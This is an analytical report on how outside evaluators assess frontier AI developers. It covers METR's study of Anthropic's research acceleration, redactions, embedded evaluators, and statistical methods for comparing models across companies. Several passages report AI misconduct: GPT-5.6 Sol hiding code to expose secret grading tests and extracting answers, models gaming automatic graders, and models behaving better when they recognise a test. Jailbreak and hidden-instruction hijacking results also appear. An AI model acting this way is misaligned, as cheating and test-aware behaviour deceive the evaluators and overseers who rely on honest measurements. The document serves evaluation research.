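One objection is that Anthropic may have made a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and one unusually good model adds 9 more. The index rises by 19 points that year, as it would if the rate had risen to 1.9 times its old level, but the following year it rises by only 10. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, accepts that this was a valid reading of the public models but argues that the newer internal models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from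 about 1.7 times, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

The internal models make a lasting change more likely. But nobody outside Anthropic can test them, so readers have to trust the scores behind the strongest answer to the objection.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more reasons from METR why the estimate could be too high. First, progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Second, the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate improvement in other work. But progress could become even faster if Anthropic automates more of its research.

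The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. Brinsa says Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

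Employees gave a much higher number in staff polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. Suppose half of the time needed to build a better model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for experiments and training runs. The whole process would then be only about 1.85 times as fast.

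A doubling is a reasonable best guess, but the evidence does not rule out a small acceleration. The estimate also covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google may have sped up by more or less, so it cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead.

METR's access still revealed information the public could not have seen. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November study, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already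 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Evidence withheld because rivals could use it

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November study, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

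Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

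This justification depends on the field being multipolar. If no other company could build similar models, publication would not accelerate anyone. With several close competitors, publishing the evidence for a warning about faster progress can speed up progress further, because rivals can copy whatever caused the speed-up. The argument is convincing for redacting training methods. It is weaker for results that show how fast progress is but not how Anthropic achieved it, although rivals could still use those results to choose which research to try. Outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic redacted the right material, since METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

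Brinsa notes that METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Others could check that judgement without giving competitors the evidence. A second outside assessor could read the unredacted, roughly 100-page report and publish whether it reached the same conclusions. thezvi recommends that the US Congress subpoena the report, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. Neither check would reveal errors in the data Anthropic supplied unless the assessor or Congress could also question staff or inspect the original records.

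METR disclosed two details of the process that also need checking. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. In addition, one member of the METR team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed the work. There is no sign that either event changed the result. But experts in this field could often work for a developer instead, so an assessor should expect conflicts of interest like this one and set rules for them in advance.

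### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with access close to that of an employee. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. The researchers could not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This arrangement is separate from the November study, which Anthropic and METR had begun to plan earlier.

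The publication terms are better than those of the November study. Anthropic cannot veto what the embedded team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic thinks an evaluator must meet: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

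METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Because these arrangements differ so much, readers need to know the tier to interpret a statement that "outside evaluators" have examined a model.

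OpenAI tried a more restricted version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

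The same article mentions the companies' fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. This fear becomes more serious when one body assesses several companies. Someone who has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI is best placed to compare them, but can also do the most damage by leaking, even by accident. An assessor can assign a separate team to each company and let the teams share only agreed measurements. That protects secrets, but each team then can't tell whether what it sees is normal elsewhere. A small group that sees everything and accepts strict limits on later employment would be a reasonable compromise.

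Staffing is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and warned that people could mistake a few findings in the areas they reach for assurance about the rest. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

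Krell is right about a complete audit, but answering a narrower question takes far fewer people. The November study took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four companies would take about 440 person-weeks a year, or roughly ten full-time staff. The supply of qualified people is a constraint at that scale, but access and the companies' consent are probably harder to get.

### Government institutes and assessors without special access

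METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access and tokens. Donations fund its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on companies to invite it.

METR's risk assessment page lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without the companies' involvement. Those three cover models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one also covers Alibaba's Qwen models. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, but neither appears in this list.

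Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't need to please donors, and they can handle classified information, which helps when a test concerns weapons. The UK's AISI has tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. But the institutes' access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements, and governments have their own interests. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared a Chinese company's models with American ones. Its measurements may be correct, but a Chinese reader could reasonably ask for confirmation from another source. The results would be more persuasive if institutes from two different countries ran the same test.

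Other assessors use only what is publicly available. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers. The platform uses benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and safety and combines the results into a risk score. No company can prevent the assessment by withdrawing its cooperation, and the same method applies to Chinese and Western developers.

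Combining several measures into a single score can hide important differences between models. Suppose a score multiplies a model's capability by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model with a capability of 80 that fails on 10% of requests scores 8, and so does one with a capability of 40 that fails on 20%. If someone finds a way around all refusals in both models, the first model's score rises to 80 and the second's to 40. Publishing both components along with the score solves most of this problem.

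The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies instead of models. Independent experts grade them on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI, using public documents and answers from companies that return a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, which covered seven companies, Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. Unlike METR's joint report, the index is meant to encourage comparison, so it puts direct pressure on companies with low grades. It also rewards disclosure, so a company that keeps good practices secret can get a worse grade than one that describes mediocre practices at length. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, which gives companies a reason to question its neutrality even though outside experts do the grading.

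| Assessor | Access | Run and funded by | Main pressure on independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and non-public information | Nonprofit, donations | Companies can refuse or leave | Four companies |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Nonprofit, donations | Anthropic chose the evaluator | One company |
| AISI and CAISI | Released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | British and American governments | National interests, need for voluntary access | Several companies |
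| Concordia AI | Models available to the public | Social enterprise in Beijing | No company consent needed, but no view inside | 15 developers |
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and questionnaires | Nonprofit, donations | The publisher's own campaigns | Seven companies in July 2025 |

Assessments with deeper access generally cover fewer companies, and they miss any that decline to take part. Public assessments miss unreleased models, which provided some of the best evidence of acceleration in the November study. It makes sense to use public monitoring for the whole field and reserve scarce expert time for developers whose public results are worrying or whose best models are still internal. An assessor should then list the companies it approached without success, so that readers can see the gaps.

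### Assurance levels and the law

Because these arrangements differ so much, a reader learns little from the word "audited". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

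With such a scale, a company could not present a short review as equivalent to permanent inspection. But the levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. A company can get a bad result from an AAL-3 audit, or a good result from an AAL-1 audit that missed the problem. None of METR's published assessments comes close to AAL-4. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR depended on information that the companies supplied, and a company with something to hide could have withdrawn.

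In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes a commitment to independent evaluation (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, so a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law. Its value for comparing developers will depend on whether the auditors examine the same things and publish their results in the same form.

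State law in California, where many of the developers are based, has not filled this gap. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

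Under all of these arrangements, the company largely decides who examines it. CNA reports that experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. These terms would help no matter who chose the auditor, but the company would still make that choice. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot replace them.

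## Making test results comparable across developers

The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI did not yield a reliable ranking, partly because each company's harness and prompts suited some models better than others. Evaluators comparing developers have to control such differences. Before the first run, they should fix the model version, task set, harness, budget, safeguard state and scoring rule. They also have to decide whether to give every model the same setup or to give each the setup in which it performs best.

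### What to fix before the first run

A product name is not precise enough to identify a model. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before, including the older checkpoint. With open-weight models, the numerical precision of the weights also matters. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers in a compressed 8-bit version, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had installed the model correctly.

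Evaluators should choose the tasks before they see any results. Otherwise they can keep the tasks that favour one developer, even without meaning to. Some tasks should be private, and some should be hard enough that the best models still fail them. If two models both score 97%, the test cannot show which is better.

The token budget needs a definition of how tokens are counted as well as a number. CAISI's coding and hacking tests allow up to a million "weighted" tokens per task. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 23% of a token, and every input token, including repeats, counts as a further 2%. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens, reads a million new ones, and processes 10 million input tokens in total because it rereads the conversation at every step, it has used 930,000 weighted tokens. A limit of one million weighted tokens can therefore be more generous than AISI's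 limit of 2.5 million ordinary ones.

A tight token limit can also hide a difference between models. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher limits, so two models may look equal at 2.5 million tokens and far apart at 100 million. Plotting the score against the tokens used, as AISI does for its network attack test, avoids having to pick a single limit.

The safeguard state is whether a model's filters are on during testing, as they are for the public, or off. The scoring rule has to cover how many attempts a model gets, whether partial progress counts, and what happens when a model refuses or cheats.

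### The same setup or each model's best setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

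Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard run cost about $26,000 and the adapter run about $19,000, so lower spending does not explain the lower Standard score. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

The effort setting affected scores much more with the Standard harness. Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum. An evaluator who tested it only at low effort would have reported less than a third of its best Standard score.

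Comparing scores from the two different harnesses is misleading, and the press did this when Astra launched. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Sol would also have scored higher with its developer's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the company's results. If Sol's 7.8% had also tripled, it would have reached about 23%. Astra is far ahead either way, but the size of its lead depends on the harness.

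ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both a common setup and each model's best setup, because they measure different things. The common setup gives every model the same minimal help. It suits comparing models and tracking progress over time, and no developer can raise its score by supplying better software. The best setup shows what a customer or an attacker could get out of a model. Safety decisions should usually rely on the best setup, since an attacker has no reason to use a poor one.

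Neither a common harness nor a separate setup for each model guarantees a fair comparison. A common harness may suit one company's models, as Anthropic's harness did in 2025. Giving each model its best setup can lead to unequal effort, because an evaluator may spend a month tuning a familiar model and a day on the others. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each model the same number of working days, letting each developer suggest settings, and freezing every setup before the real test.

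The tuning should also use practice tasks that are separate from the test tasks. Suppose an evaluator tries 31 setups on the same 50 tasks, and each setup has a true success rate of 50%. If luck affects each setup independently, the best of them will score around 64%. CAISI avoided this inflation when it tested whether hidden instructions in emails and documents could hijack an agent. For each model, it used a development set to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack on different cases. The attack could differ between models, but CAISI used the same procedure to choose it.

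### How to score a model that cheats

METR (2026) could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

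METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, so the comparison between the two companies' models depends on the scoring rule.

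Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success and 75% if the evaluator discards those six tasks.

Each rule for scoring cheating biases the results in a different way. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task without cheating but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success makes the score partly a measure of how badly the evaluator secured the test. Discarding the attempts removes the tasks on which the model cheated, and for Sol this left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

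METR did not treat any of the three numbers as reliable. It judged from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That seems reasonable for one model, but it would not support a precise ranking of two models.

When comparing developers, evaluators should publish each model's score under all three rules and its rate of cheating. If the models rank differently under different rules, evaluators should close the loopholes and rerun every model, including the ones that did not cheat. They should also keep the instructions the same, because METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

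### How many runs a comparison needs

In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results alone do not establish that Anthropic's model was twice as good at this task.

Fisher's exact test is one way to check whether so few runs can support that conclusion. There were 9 successes in 20 runs. If the choice of model made no difference, any 9 of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the successful ones. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 runs from 20, and in 62,120 of them one model gets at least six of the successes. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. (The figure of about a quarter given earlier for a similar comparison let the total number of successes vary. Fisher's test holds it at nine and is more cautious with small samples.)

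These runs do not show that the models are equal either. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) extends from a 12-point lead for GPT-5.5 to a 60-point lead for Mythos Preview. Even if the true rates were 60% and 30%, ten runs per model would give a significant difference with Fisher's test only about one time in eight.

To find the number of runs needed, let p₁ and p₂ be the two true success rates and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of runs per model is:

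n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the models' rates are 60% and 30%, the evaluator needs about 42 runs per model, or about 49 if they plan to use Fisher's test. Smaller differences need many more runs, about 390 per model to tell 50% from 40%.

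AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so 42 runs of each of two models could take 8.4 billion tokens. The cost probably explains why evaluators settle for 10 runs, but 10 are still too few. Journalists have read a lot into even smaller gaps. When the earlier Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. Axios also had results from other hacking tasks, but these success counts alone are compatible with either model being much better.

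Partial progress gives more information than a count of complete successes. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs, compared with 6 and 7 for the strongest closed models. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 6 against 1, just short of significance, and 0.02 for 7 against 1. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It also never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. Together, these results are good evidence for the institutes' conclusion that Kimi K3 was significantly weaker.

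Evaluators should not count each step of an attack as a separate trial. A model that gets stuck at step 10 never attempts step 11, so ten runs of a 32-step attack are not 320 independent observations. Repeating one attack also gives information only about the network it targets. Evaluators who want to compare general hacking ability should usually run both models on many networks rather than 42 times on one.

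### Refusals, contamination and test awareness

Some distortions cause trouble only when they affect one developer's models more than another's, because that can change the ranking.

A refusal usually counts as a failure. Suppose model A can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 20 of those 60, while model B can solve 45 and refuses none. A scores 40 and B scores 45, so the less capable model scores higher. To reduce this problem, CAISI switched off the filters around the American models when it measured capabilities. It did not remove the refusal training from any model, so some refusals could still have lowered the scores.

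To test safeguards, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a private host would. Run this way, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop software exploits. These are the right two configurations to report, but confusing them would mislead readers. A closed model's capability score with filters off describes a system that ordinary customers cannot use. For an open-weight model, even the score with refusals in place may be too reassuring, since anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing.

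Contamination means that a model has access to answers it should not have, either from its training data or during the test. CAISI searched its old test logs for cases where models got answers during the test. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people confirmed them. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found an answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. CAISI found no such case among the Anthropic, DeepSeek or Alibaba models it checked. The models had different numbers of runs and the tool could miss cases, so these counts are not reliable estimates of how often each model finds answers online.

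Still, they allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If all three of GPT-5's online answers came from a single pass through the 40 challenges, they added 7.5 points. That would explain less than a quarter of the 34-point gap, but it could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

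CAISI also found models fooling the automatic grader. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server hang, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models found such loopholes in a set of 15 tasks, where each false success adds almost 7 percentage points to the score for a single run. On a set of 498 coding problems, o4-mini passed five by gaming the tests, which added only one percentage point to its score.

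Private tasks protect against contamination from training, but not always equally across developers. CAISI sends its questions to American models through commercial cloud services and runs Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. The American companies could therefore in principle see the questions, while DeepSeek and Z.ai could not. Regularly replacing the private tasks reduces this risk, as do contracts that forbid keeping the data.

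Test awareness matters most in propensity evaluations. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. If one company's models recognise tests more often than another's, they may look safer without being safer. Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of real situations and model B in 6%, but each misbehaves in only 1% of the tests it recognises. If A recognises 80% of tests and B recognises 20%, A misbehaves in 2.8% of tests and B in 5%, so A gets the better result even though it misbehaves more often in real situations.

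An evaluator can search each model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often they appear. This works only if the evaluator can see the raw reasoning of every model, and even then a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. As a second check, the evaluator can test each model on scenarios that range from obviously artificial to very realistic. If a model behaves much worse as the scenarios become more realistic, its average score probably understates the danger.

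### How CAISI compared Chinese and American models

CAISI has published the most prominent government comparisons between developers. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and hacking. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

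Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, accepted several of CAISI's scores for DeepSeek but objected to the one for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The scores CAISI measured on three question-answering benchmarks were close to those DeepSeek had reported, but the SWE-bench Verified score was much lower, which Lambert and Brand blamed on a weak harness. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and token budget.

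CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was better designed. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the same harness and token budgets for all models, and included two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

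| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, private (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
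| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that the first three rows of the table account for most of the gap. The table supports this, since V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three benchmarks and beats it on four of the other six. They also criticize two of the three results because CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically, and because it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard.

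The ARC-AGI-2 complaint is weak, because CAISI scored every model the same way. The estimated hacking score is a more serious problem, since nobody can check it against a full run. But dropping all three benchmarks would not make the comparison fairer, because the benchmarks that account for the gap are also the ones that remain difficult. Both models score above 90% on the three mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

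The results on the private tests are consistent with DeepSeek having trained on public benchmarks, deliberately or not. However, PortBench's tasks are harder than SWE-bench Verified's and of a different kind, so DeepSeek may be worse at them. A direct test for contamination would be to write new problems of the same kind as those in a public benchmark and compare how much each model's score drops.

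Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI used a simple harness, a loop with basic tools, instead of the coding software in which developers train their models. They mention that benchmarks make translating a program into another language look impossible for AI, although someone had already moved Bun, a large software project, to another programming language with a million changed lines. This example shows that simple harnesses can understate what models can do, but it doesn't show that they understate Chinese models' abilities more than American models', which would have to be true for the comparison to be biased.

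Test settings can still disadvantage one model in particular. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one mathematics test, ahead of Opus 4.8's 97.1%, but it would have been behind without it. CAISI deserves credit for using the prompt and disclosing its effect. Adding a run in each developer's preferred harness would do the same for agentic tests and answer much of the criticism.

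Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks it is larger. CAISI's evidence makes it likely that American models led on hard tasks in mid-2026, but the size of their lead is quite uncertain.

Political presentation has made these comparisons less credible than the measurements deserve. When CAISI released the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". The institute has since become CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the institute's tasks. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. Without new reports, outsiders can't check whether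 it has improved its methods.

### What happens when two institutes test the same model

In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They compared it with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports conflicting results on whether o1 was better at hacking than other models. On US AISI's 40 public challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, most of them private. On those at "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best of the other models solved 46%.

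The two teams used different tasks, so neither result is a failed replication of the other. The American lead was only four challenges, and the institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. o1 also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, so a suite with more cryptography would have favoured it. If either institute had worked alone, its readers could have been confident in a possibly wrong answer about whether o1 was better at hacking.

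The version of o1 they received also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both teams adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. This was sensible, because otherwise they would have measured a software fault. But these changes were designed for o1's particular weaknesses, which makes a strict comparison with the other models harder.

The Kimi K3 assessment was a closer collaboration, and the institutes published one set of results. It also provides an unplanned check on reproducibility. UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing software exploits. CAISI's report from two weeks earlier had scored the same model at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second score had a similar error, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25. The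 difference may come from a change in the harness or from chance, and the joint assessment does not explain it.

Institutes could find the cause of such differences in stages. Each would first run the same tasks on the same model version with its own harness, then repeat them with the other's. If the gap closes when both use the same harness, the difference in harnesses caused it. If the gap remains, they can compare graders by scoring each other's transcripts, and then look at how each institute served the model.

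## Measuring how far apart the developers are

A fair test shows which of two models is better at one kind of task. To measure how far apart their developers are, an evaluator has to combine many tests, including some that only one of the models has taken, and convert the difference in score into months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides a scale for this. METR used a version of it in its November study of Anthropic.

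### How many benchmarks become one scale

The method resembles chess ratings, which, as Epoch AI points out, can be given to puzzles as well as players. One set of results can therefore measure both how good the players are and how hard the puzzles are. In the index, AI models replace the players and benchmarks replace the puzzles. Exam designers use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams.

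Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model that improves from 145 to 150 should go from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models better, but over a narrower range. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

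Because models and benchmarks share a scale, the index can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one. Model C scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.2, C is 5 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 5 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 10 points harder, and B is 10 points more capable than A.

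Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This requires many overlapping results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, so a company that the index ranks helped to design the method. But Epoch owns the index and publishes its code, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

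Only differences between capability scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves the expected benchmark scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Actual scores differ from the formula's predictions, so Epoch estimates a typical error for each benchmark and gives each model a 90% credible interval. For scores near 50%, a typical error of 10 percentage points would correspond to about 2 ECI points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about 5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the error. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

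The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they chose it for simplicity. The formula still fits fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The index also covers mainly tasks that are easy to verify, the weakness METR noted in its study of Anthropic.

### From points to months

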